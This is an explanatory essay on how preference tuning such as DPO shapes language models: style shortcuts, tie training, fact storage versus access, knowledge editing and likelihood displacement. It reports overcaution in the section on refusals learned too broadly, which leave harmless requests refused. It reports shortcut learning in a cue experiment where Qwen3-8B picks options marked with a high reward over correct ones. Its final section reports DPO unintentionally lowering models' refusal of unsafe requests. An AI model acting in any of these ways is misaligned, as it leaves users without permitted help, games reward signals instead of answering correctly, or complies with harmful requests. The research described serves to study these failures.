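If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, a guess based only on bullet points will pick out the large model's answer 70% of the time. Generating more pairs doesn't change that figure.

The stylistic differences in real preference data are large. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a comparable dataset whose answers came from many models and were ranked by a judge, the figure was 55%. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such bias towards length, but their answers could still be told apart by other features. For one OLMo 2 pair and one other pair, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers to mathematics problems, using eleven formatting features such as bold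 type and hash signs, but not length. Given a random chosen answer and a random rejected one, the classifier would score the chosen one higher 83% of the time for the first pair and every time for the second.

Curci and colleagues found that models trained on single-pair data became much better at ordering their training pairs than models trained on the judged data, but improved less on benchmarks. This is consistent with the models learning to recognise which model wrote an answer. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not remove the style features and retrain. Instead, they increased the number of models that wrote the answers, which raised the average benchmark score for three of the four models they trained.

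### Style inside a model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) intervened directly on style features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They left Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, unchanged and trained an adapter to turn these features up or down at one layer. They trained it on the UltraFeedback pairs using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. An automated classifier identified features for style, such as list formatting and punctuation, and features for what the researchers call alignment, such as ethics, safety and honesty.

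The adapter lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58. When the researchers cancelled its changes to style features, the loss rose to 5.12, so more than half of the improvement disappeared. Cancelling its changes to alignment features raised the loss only to 2.63. The contrast was weaker in the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not change style features. With its new adapter, the 2B model scored 60.1 instead of 56.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

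The adapter damaged the models badly. The 2B model's score on school math problems fell from 53% to 7%, and its open-ended answers became much worse. So the study is better evidence of what the UltraFeedback pairs reward than of what a usable tuned model has learned.

### A cue beside the right answer

Correct labels do not prevent this kind of learning. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice commonsense questions. The correct option in each question had the note "(Reward: 5)" next to it, and every wrong option had "(Reward: 0)". In each preference pair, the chosen answer was the correct letter and the rejected answer was a random wrong one, so every label was correct.

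Jia and Wu then moved the high reward to a wrong option. After DPO with $\beta = 0.05$, the model gave that option's letter the highest score on 80.9% of test questions, compared with 6% when the questions had no notes. The figure was 61.9% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.0% after SFT on the same questions.

In the simplified model, "names the option marked 5" is true of every chosen answer and no rejected one, so its average difference is 1, the largest possible. "Is correct" has the same average difference, so the pairs don't favor either rule, and reading the note may be easier than answering the question. In SFT experiments with the same design, the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "reward."

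The DPO result comes from only one model. It uses the model's scores for single letters because the test cut off its written answers before they reached a conclusion. With $\beta = 0.5$, the model scored option A highest on every question, so that setting provided no information about the cue.

### Ties

Developers can weaken the influence of an unwanted feature by adding pairs in which it doesn't predict which answer is chosen. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. A tie consists of two answers of equal quality that differ in irrelevant features, and one is randomly labeled as chosen. For example, "Sydney." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." could form a tie because they are equally wrong.

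With random labels, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers in the ties is zero, so ties do not push the model towards either style, but they do penalize any preference it already has. If the model scores the two answers equally, the expected loss on a tie is 0.69. If it scores the full sentence two points higher, the expected loss rises to 1.13, because the model is confidently wrong half the time. In the simplified model, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties and irrelevant features have five times the variance in ties that they have in ordinary pairs, the weight on those features falls to at most 37.5% of its former size.

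The researchers tested ties on a language model using a dataset they built of choices between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. The building's age, the size of the lobby and three other details only correlated with quality during training. A model trained with ordinary DPO picked the better hotel in 92.3% of test pairs with the same correlations, and in 64.2% when the researchers reversed them. With ties in the training data, these accuracies were 92.4% and 86.7%.

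*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found that some ties are much more useful than others. A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally, so they first trained a model on the ordinary pairs and then kept the ties on which its two scores differed most. On a similar hotel task with the correlations reversed, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 500 selected ties reached 92.1%, against 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two answers always won and usually contained more emojis. When the safer answer had fewer emojis at test time, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

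In all these experiments, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had added them. With real data, somebody has to judge that two answers are equally good. The method's developers accept that ties cannot improve a model beyond the quality of that judgment, in the comments on a post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. If a judge considered "Sydney" and "Canberra" equally good answers, the resulting tie would train the model to ignore the difference.

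### Where preference is the right standard

Preference pairs do not mark any feature as irrelevant. Whether a taste for short paragraphs is a fault or a success depends on what the developer wanted. When the aim is a particular tone or format, what people prefer is exactly what the developer needs to know. If users like a calm reply better than a curt one, there is no further fact about which reply is better that the comparison could miss. (A confident tone is a harder case, because raters may like it in a wrong answer too.)

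Comparisons can also teach a model when to refuse. A company has to decide which requests its model should decline, and pairs in which a refusal beats a dangerous answer express that decision. These pairs share a feature across thousands of requests, so the model learns it quickly, but it can learn it too broadly. If refusals win more often than they lose across the dataset, the first gradient step makes every refusal more probable, including refusals of harmless requests. The data must therefore also include enough pairs in which refusing a harmless request loses.

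### Choosing among available answers

Comparisons also teach choice well, meaning a shift of probability among answers that the model already produces. The formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the result depends on that reference probability. The Australia model says Canberra with probability 0.2. If $\beta = 1$ and the reward for Canberra is one point higher than the reward for each of the other two cities, that probability rises to 0.40. With a three-point lead, it rises to 0.83.

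If a second model produces Canberra once in a million answers, the same three-point lead raises the probability to about 0.00002. The lead would have to be $13.8\beta$ to make Canberra as probable as all other answers together, compared with $1.4\beta$ for the first model.

The two models differ even more when a developer collects comparisons. If the developer samples two answers from the first model, exactly one is Canberra 32% of the time, and a rater who knows the capital can choose it. With the second model, this happens in about two of every million pairs, so raters may never see the right answer.

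The same kind of choice can also recur across prompts, as style does. A model may have stored both a popular misconception and the correct account for hundreds of subjects. If raters consistently prefer the correct account, and if something in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two kinds of answer, training can strengthen that distinction across all those subjects at once. This would improve the model's access even to facts that appear in none of the pairs. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the cue experiment suggests that training may instead strengthen an easier distinction that happens to fit the same pairs.

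### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation for these strengths in *LIMA* (2023). They turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant by SFT on only 1,000 carefully selected examples. From this they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. The hypothesis covers preference tuning too, although *LIMA* used no preference pairs.

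*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. Supporters point to small datasets like the one in *LIMA*, methods that adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as it contains, and prompts that make a pretrained model follow instructions without further training. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training than the hypothesis would suggest. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) adds that the change from an ordinary model to a reasoning model may go deeper than style.

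Part of this dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score on a task using the model's parameters. The program may contain training examples, new parameters or a prompt. If it is short, the model already holds most of what the task requires. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, programs of at most 151 kilobytes performed strongly.

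They also found that a model with only pretraining could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best score, while the same model after post-training needed far less. This partly supports both sides. Pretraining brought the abilities within reach, consistent with the hypothesis, but bringing them out fully took much more than teaching the model a format.

A small program can still contain new facts. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." is 37 bytes long, so 151 kilobytes could hold about 4,000 such facts. The measurements therefore show how little information a model must be given to perform well on these tasks, but they do not show whether later training can also add knowledge.

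## Whether preference tuning can add facts

Preference tuning can teach a model a fact that its pretraining text never contained if someone writes that fact into the chosen answer. If the model being trained generates both answers, the preference label can only favor something the model already produces, from memory or by guessing. Many experiments mix these two situations, so their results are easier to interpret if we separate whether a model has stored a fact from whether it states it.

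### Storage times access

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, write the chance of a correct answer as a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{stated} \mid \text{stored})$$

The number of facts a model states correctly depends on storage and access. Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts. A model has stored 700 of them and states a stored fact 60% of the time, so it answers 420 questions correctly. Raising access to 80% would bring the total to 560. Even with perfect access, the model could not exceed 700 without storing more facts. Storing another 100 facts while access stays at 60% would bring the total to 480.

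When a model fails to state a fact it has stored, it may give a wrong or outdated answer, or do something else, such as decline to answer. Suppose it answers wrongly for 30% of its stored facts and declines for 10%, which leaves access at 60%. Training that cuts wrong answers to 10% raises access to 80% only if correct answers replace the wrong ones. If the model declines instead, it makes fewer false statements but still answers only 420 questions correctly.

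The product leaves out lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, random guessing would add about 75 correct answers from the 300 facts that the model has not stored. Researchers also cannot observe storage directly, since a model may guess correctly or answer wrongly despite having stored the fact. They look for indirect signs, such as how often the correct answer appears when they sample many answers to the same question.

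### The text and the mark

Suppose a model's pretraining text never mentioned Canberra, and a developer writes a preference pair about Australia's capital, with "Canberra" as the chosen answer and "Sydney" as the rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the tokens in "Canberra", so the model can learn the name from this pair much as it would from SFT. The preference label adds no information, because the developer had already decided which answer to prefer.

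Now suppose the developer samples both answers from the model and gets "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The only information from outside the model is then which answer the developer marks as better, and neither choice supplies the correct answer, Canberra.

A rater's preference can help a model store a fact if the model happens to guess it. Asked twice whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that doesn't know will often answer "yes" once and "no" once, and a rater who knows the capital can pick the correct answer. Training on that choice may turn the guess into a stable answer, which would be a new stored fact supplied by the rater. This is practical when there are few possible answers, but not when the model would almost never guess the right one.

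### The pull of the reference model

In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model sets a further limit, even when the right answer does earn a reward. Yamamoto and Kawahara derive it from the fact that the best possible policy $\pi^*$ must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model itself, which pays no penalty. Rearranging that inequality gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

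where $\Delta r$ is the increase in average reward.

Raising the probability of "Canberra" to 0.5 requires a divergence of about 0.22 if it starts at 0.2, and about 6.2, or 28 times as much, if it starts at one in a million. If the reward for "Canberra" is one point higher than for any other answer, the average reward can rise by at most one point. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence therefore cannot exceed 1, far below the 6.2 needed when the probability starts at one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10, but a one-point lead still raises that probability only to about 2%.

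Yamamoto and Kawahara extend the argument from outputs to storage. They assume that a model's stored knowledge depends on its parameters only through its output probabilities, and changes at most in proportion to them. It follows that a model that stays close to its reference neither gains nor loses much stored knowledge. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, but a model can hold a fact that hardly affects its answers, and the distinction between storage and access relies on that possibility. The argument therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a gentle preference stage leaves stored facts alone. It also describes the ideal optimum, and a DPO run that lasts too long or uses too large a step size can go well past that point.

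### New facts and new errors

Some of the caution about teaching facts after pretraining comes from work on SFT. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned these examples more slowly than ones that matched what they already knew, and as they learned them, they made more mistakes about things they had previously got right. The researchers concluded that models acquire most factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trace the added mistakes to existing knowledge degrading during training. They propose a form of SFT that counters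 this with self-distillation, in which the model also learns from its own earlier outputs.

This gives developers a reason to build factual preference data from facts the model has only partly learned, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) did in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They first trained two Llama chat models on pairs of biographies, preferring the one in each pair with the larger share of facts supported by an outside source. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote biographies in which 91.9% of statements were supported, up from 86.4%. But its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.2% on short questions about particular people and things, and from 82.9% to 56.0% on questions with a false premise, such as one about a prize that somebody never won.

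Yuan and colleagues then split the biographies into single facts and asked the model repeatedly whether each fact was true. They kept the facts it had judged both true and false, and turned these contradictory answers into about 2,000 new preference pairs. Adding these pairs raised accuracy on the short questions to 77.3% and on the false premises to 67.3%. The average over all four of their tests rose from 72.6 to 76.2, still below the untuned model's 78.2. They report an average gain of 3.45% over five training methods and both models.

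Each new pair contains one "true" and one "false" response, so the preference label can indicate the correct answer without any new text. This also makes the gains hard to classify. A model that sometimes answers "true" and sometimes "false" may have stored the fact but fail to state it reliably, or it may be guessing.

### Correct answers on the rejected side

Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments separate the two factors more clearly, because they use one stage of training for each.

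The storage stage continues pretraining on synthetic text that explains the contents of a small set of documents in many wordings. The variety matters because a model that has seen a fact in only one wording often cannot answer questions about it. The access stage trains the model on preference pairs, in which the chosen answer is a reference answer prepared from the documents and the rejected answer is the model's own response to the same question.

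This would be a sensible way to suppress errors if the model's responses were mostly wrong, but after the storage stage, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct in one experiment and 85% in the other. In one pair, the question is how the last man on Earth reacts to the Chrysler Building. The reference answer and the model's answer contain the same correct option, but the model's answer is 116 words long and the reference answer is 76.

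DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including the words that state the correct fact. The reference answers also share a template that the model's responses lack, so nearly every pair contains the same difference in style, which strongly influences training from the first update.

The remedy, style-debiased DPO, starts with a judge model, which scores from 0 to 1 how well each rejected answer agrees with the facts. If the score is below 0.5, the pair goes into training as usual. Otherwise the method swaps the two answers, so that the model's own response becomes the preferred one. The loss for one pair is

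$$c\,\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big] + (1-c)\,w\,\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the rejected answer is wrong and 0 if correct, and $p$ is the share of pairs in which it is wrong. The quantity $\Delta$ is how much the log-probability of the reference answer has changed since training began, minus the same change for the model's response.

The weight $w$ makes the two groups' effects on style cancel out. If 100 of 300 pairs have a wrong rejected answer, $p$ is 1/3 and $w$ is 0.5. The 100 ordinary pairs push towards the style of the reference answers with a total strength of 100, and the 200 swapped pairs push away from it with a strength of $200 \times 0.5 = 100$. This leaves the difference in facts, which only the ordinary pairs contain. Discarding the 200 swapped pairs would not cancel the effect on style, because the other 100 would still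 push towards that style.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. The swapped pairs also taught the model not to stop, because every reference answer ended right after giving the answer. In early trials, the model repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, so the researchers had to remove the end-of-answer token from the loss.

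### What the second stage adds

They ran the method on two benchmarks with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On QuALITY, the model had to answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions about long texts from memory. AToKE tests facts that change over time. For instance, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal, and the model must name the right club for the period in the question.

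| Training | QuALITY accuracy | AToKE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.24% | 0.086 |
| After continued pretraining | 56.21% | 0.885 |
| Then DPO | 52.77% | 0.738 |
| Then style-debiased DPO instead | 59.17% | 0.982 |

Most of the improvement came from continued pretraining on text, which added 15 percentage points on QuALITY, while the successful preference stage added 3. On AToKE, pretraining added 0.80 and the preference stage added 0.10. Ordinary DPO made results worse on both benchmarks, although it used the same reference answers.

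The QuALITY figure of 52.77% comes from DPO with its original learning rate and unfiltered pairs. At lower learning rates, DPO reached up to 56.53%, about the same as with no preference stage. With the original rate halved and only pairs whose rejected answer was wrong, it did no better, scoring 56.13%. The style-debiased version reached 59.17% at the same halved rate, so the swapped pairs seem to matter.

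That figure also comes from the best point of a single training run, halfway through the data. Over three runs with different random seeds, the best points averaged 58.55%. By the end of the data, the average had fallen to 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the model without a preference stage, and one run had fallen below that model. To keep the larger gain, a developer would have to know when to stop training.

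On AToKE the contrast is larger. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on the new facts from 0.892 to 0.620, while the style-debiased version raised it to 0.987. The order was the same with two other models. Qwen3-8B went from 0.844 to 0.485 with DPO and to 0.890 with the debiased version, while Gemma4-E2B went from 0.684 to 0.673 with DPO and to 0.916 with the debiased version. Only 27% of the rejected answers were correct for Gemma, compared with 87% for Qwen, which fits the explanation that DPO lowers accuracy by making correct answers less likely.

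Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the second stage improves access to facts the model already stores. Their best argument is that DPO failed with the same chosen answers, so the text of those answers cannot account for the gain by itself. But the two methods use that text differently, and the pairs with a wrong rejected answer still train the model on a correct one, so the second stage may also store some new facts.

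Style may also have played a larger part than the name "style-debiased DPO" suggests. Before this stage, the model's answers on QuALITY averaged 28 words and usually gave no reasons. Afterwards they averaged 200 words, and the model recalled the story before choosing an option. When asked why a character could not use his own bathroom, the model answered before DPO that it was out of order. After DPO, it retold part of the story and correctly answered that he was trying to sneak off the ship. Writing out a recollection may have given the model access to the fact. This does not always work, since the model could also tell a coherent but false version of a story just as confidently.

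The evidence has other gaps. GPT-5 mini scored the training pairs on both benchmarks and graded the answers on AToKE, and no human checked its judgments. The AToKE results come from a single random seed. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The judge also indicates whether the rejected answer is correct, which ordinary preference data do not.

### Four ways to train recall

A test of access alone should ask about facts that appear nowhere in the training data. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four training methods. They used questions with short factual answers, told the models to answer without reasoning, and removed every test question about a fact that also occurred in training.

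All four methods used the known answers, but in different ways. SFT trained the model on the correct answer to each question. DPO trained it to prefer the correct answer over the most common wrong answer among 16 samples from the original model. Rejection fine-tuning had the current model answer each question five times, trained it on one of the correct answers, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning also sampled five answers at a time. It gave each a verifiable reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and made the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

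The table gives the average accuracy of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

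DPO gained less than two points on every test, even though every preference pair included the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the model barely improved even on the questions it was trained on, so DPO apparently neither taught the model the facts in the chosen answers nor helped it recall others. With SFT, the model quickly learned the training answers on the same benchmark but improved little on new questions.

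These results count against DPO on fixed pairs, but Yang and colleagues did not test online DPO, which samples new answers as the model changes. They credit the success of reinforcement learning to the combination of sampling from the current model and learning from both correct and incorrect answers. Rejection fine-tuning samples from the current model but learns only from correct answers, while DPO on fixed pairs learns from both kinds of answers without sampling new ones.

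The gain from reinforcement learning is evidence of how much the models had stored but did not output. To see which facts it recovered, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and counted the correct ones. Where the model's most likely answer had been wrong, training corrected it for about 84% of questions if the correct answer had appeared at least 65 times in the sample, about 52% if it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% if it had never appeared.

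The absence of a correct answer from 128 samples does not show that the model lacks the fact. An answer with a probability of 0.5% will be absent from 128 samples more than half the time. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The model gave 40 answers to each question over eight passes through the data, so it sometimes produced the correct one, and the reward then made that answer more probable.

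With many attempts per question, the trained models lost most of their advantage over the original. On Natural Questions, one or two answers from a trained model were as likely to include a correct one as 16 or 32 from the original. With 256 attempts, the original nearly caught up. Training had mostly taken correct answers that the original model rarely gave and made them some of the most likely. On SimpleQA, where the models were initially right only about 4% of the time, no method helped.

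The same open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave the rewards and graded the tests, which could have inflated the results. In a check of 200 answers, its grades matched human grades 92% of the time, and it never accepted an answer that people rejected.

### Knowledge inside tuned models

If later training mostly changes how a model accesses its facts, where it stores them should stay much the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pretrained Llama and Mistral models with versions that had gone through SFT alone or all later stages of training.

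They gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal state at one layer and one word with the state from the true statement. If the output moved from "false" towards "true", that position was involved in handling the fact. Repeating this for every layer and word produced a map of the positions involved.

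The maps hardly changed. For the Llama model, the correlation between the maps before and after all later training was between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. The correlation was highest on the set of facts taken from SFT data.

Du and colleagues also moved internal states between models. States from the pretrained model almost always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse transfer often failed. Later training had therefore kept the old representations of facts usable and developed some new ones. The difference between the average states for true and false statements also persisted after tuning. A classifier built from that difference in the pretrained Llama model sorted true from false statements inside the fully tuned model about as well as one built from the tuned model itself, within four percentage points on all six test sets.

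These results fit the view that pretraining stores most facts, but they do not settle the question. A map averages over many statements to show where a model handles facts of a certain kind, so training could store a new fact in the usual place without changing the map. The comparison also covers SFT and complete training recipes, so it does not isolate the effect of preference pairs.

### Editing facts with DPO

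Preference tuning most clearly adds facts when it is used for knowledge editing, which is meant to change particular facts in a trained model and leave the rest alone. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) treats each edit as a preference pair. For example, an outdated model might answer "France" when asked who won the football World Cup in Qatar. The developer supplies "Argentina" as the chosen answer, and the model's current answer becomes the rejected one.

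Their variant of DPO updates the rejected answer as the model changes, and generates each word of it after the preceding words of the new answer. Suppose the edit changes Lionel Messi's birthplace from "Rosario, Argentina" to "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which could weaken a true association between the two. In the variant, the model predicts the country after "Milan" and will probably say "Italy". That word is then the same in both answers, so its effects on training cancel.

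Rozner and colleagues made 100 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. Averaged over four datasets, the edited model gave the new answer 90.2% of the time, including when they rephrased the question. On the dataset of counterfactual edits, which replace true facts with invented ones, the rate was 86.7%. The model could not have stored those invented answers in pretraining, so better access to stored facts cannot explain the result.

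All these facts came from the edit request. A developer who sampled two answers from the outdated model would probably have got "France" twice. The text of the chosen answer is enough to store the fact. Rozner and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains the same kind of layer on the new answer alone. That method succeeded 87.7% of the time on Llama 3 8B, and on Llama 2 7B it did slightly better than the DPO variant, at 93.1% against 92.8%.

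The rejected answer and the reference model mainly helped protect other knowledge. After 100 edits to Llama 3 8B, the DPO variant scored 41.7% on a measure of how well unrelated knowledge stays unchanged, compared with 10.6% for training on the new answer alone. Even the DPO variant disturbed much of the unrelated knowledge.

This success is compatible with the flat results for DPO in the recall experiments, where a correct answer was also available in every pair. The editing method trains on one fact at a time, for an average of 29 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is 100 times the rate that damaged the QuALITY model. Rozner and colleagues also tested the facts they had edited, while Yang and colleagues tested facts other than those they had trained on. A model can learn facts it is trained on repeatedly without getting better at recalling other facts.

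Even after a successful edit, the model often fails to apply the new fact to related questions. The edited Llama 3 model correctly answered only 40.9% of questions that depended on the fact indirectly, for example by reversing the relation or asking about a consequence.

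## What training does to the right answer when both answers are wrong

In the editing experiments, every pair contained the answer the developer wanted, but a wrong-over-wrong pair consists of two incorrect answers. When a rater prefers "Sydney" to "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia, the DPO loss for that pair has no term for "Canberra". Training on the pair still changes the probability of "Canberra", because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1 and the model computes them with shared parameters.

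### One update, three cities

The effect of the first cause is easiest to see in a model whose answers are single tokens and which has a separate parameter for each. A language model gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The DPO loss depends on the model in training only through $\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l$, the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Both log-probabilities contain the same sum over all tokens, which cancels and leaves the difference between the two logits, $z_w - z_l$. An update therefore raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by the same amount $d$, and leaves all the others unchanged. The size of $d$ depends on the learning rate, on $\beta$ and on how well the model already separates the pair.

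An absent answer $a$ keeps its logit, but its probability changes because the total changes:

$$\pi_a' = \frac{\pi_a}{1 + \pi_w(e^d - 1) - \pi_l(1 - e^{-d})}$$

It gains exactly when the denominator is below 1, which means

$$\pi_l > e^d\, \pi_w$$

With $d = 1$, the rejected answer must have been more than 2.72 times as probable as the chosen one. The table shows the effect of an update of that size in three cases, listing probabilities in the order Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra.

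| Before | Preference | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Canberra over Sydney | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Sydney over Melbourne | 0.81, 0.07, 0.12 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Melbourne over Sydney | 0.35, 0.37, 0.27 |

In the second row, Canberra loses two fifths of its probability although no comparison included it. In the third, it gains because Sydney started out seven times as probable as Melbourne and lost more probability than Melbourne gained. Training the first model to prefer Melbourne to Sydney, where Sydney is only 1.67 times as probable, would leave Canberra at 0.17.

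The right answer loses the most probability when raters prefer the model's most likely error, and it can gain probability when they reject that error. If raters tend to make the same mistakes as the model, the first case will be more common.

Canberra's gain in the third row does not depend on Canberra being correct. If the model had also given some probability to Perth, the update would have raised it by the same 37%. The model's most probable answer is still wrong, since Melbourne has overtaken Sydney.

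Repeated training on the same pair eventually reverses the gain, because the changes to the logits add up. Canberra's probability peaks at 0.274 when Sydney and Melbourne become equally probable, at a total $d$ of about 0.97. It falls below its starting value of 0.2 when the total passes 1.95, and is 0.09 when the total reaches 3.

Real training can go further. If 73% of raters prefer Sydney to Melbourne, Sydney's reward is one point higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum then multiplies the odds of Sydney against Melbourne by about $e^{10}$. In the simple model this takes a total $d$ of 5, which leaves Canberra with a probability of 0.003. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that there is no finite optimum if all raters agree. The same holds if there is only one rater. The two logits then keep moving apart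 until the developer stops training.

Canberra's probability falls because of the route gradient descent takes from the starting point, not because the loss requires it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can minimize the DPO loss with any probabilities for answers outside the data. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 99% would also minimize the loss if it split the remaining 1% between Sydney and Melbourne in the right proportion.

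Kim and colleagues also derive a rule under which absent answers keep exactly the same probability, but the rule leaves out the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to 1. This omission hardly matters for long answers, because each has a tiny probability and changing it barely affects the total. It does matter when a few short answers hold most of the probability, or when sentences differ in one word. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and "The capital of Australia is Melbourne." share an opening that cancels from the DPO loss, so training acts mainly on the choice of city.

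### When the chosen answer also falls

A real model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. It computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state by that token's list of weights, its unembedding. Because the logits share the hidden state instead of each having a separate parameter, a change to the hidden state moves every logit at once.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the hidden state is a single number for how negative the reply should be, with weights of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To widen the lead of "No" over "Never", training has to lower that number. Lowering it by 1 takes 2 from the logit of "Never" and 1 from the logit of "No", and adds 1 to the logit of "Yes". The loss improves, the chosen answer becomes less likely, and its opposite becomes more likely. (Training also adjusts the weights, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome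 depends on which effect is larger.)

By 2024, researchers had noticed that the probability of chosen answers often falls during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Others had blamed long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, so Razin and colleagues tested a case with none of these. Each model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on a single prompt.

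Displacement occurred in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. When the preference was for "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

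Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. Here $W$ is a token's unembedding, and the brackets stand for the sum of the products of the two lists. If the unembedding of "Canberra" resembles that of "Sydney" more than that of "Melbourne", preferring Sydney lifts Canberra relative to other absent answers, and otherwise it lowers it. These resemblances come from pretraining and need not reflect which city is the capital.

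For longer answers they derive a score for how similar the two answers look to the model:

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each answer's tokens. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen by this score. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers lost, and with the lowest scores the chosen answers gained. Counting how many edits turn one text into the other did not predict the losses.

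### Two bad answers and a missing refusal

In a wrong-over-wrong pair, displacement takes probability away from a chosen answer that is itself wrong. Whether this helps depends on where that probability goes, and one of the experiments by Razin and colleagues bears directly on whether it goes to the right answer.

One experiment used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model identified the refusals. Refusals ranked above answers that complied, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same type. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

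The researchers then trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two answers that complied. In the second set, both answers in every pair are wrong because neither refuses. Refusals became rarer after training on either set. Training the models to prefer one harmful answer over another did not make refusals more likely.

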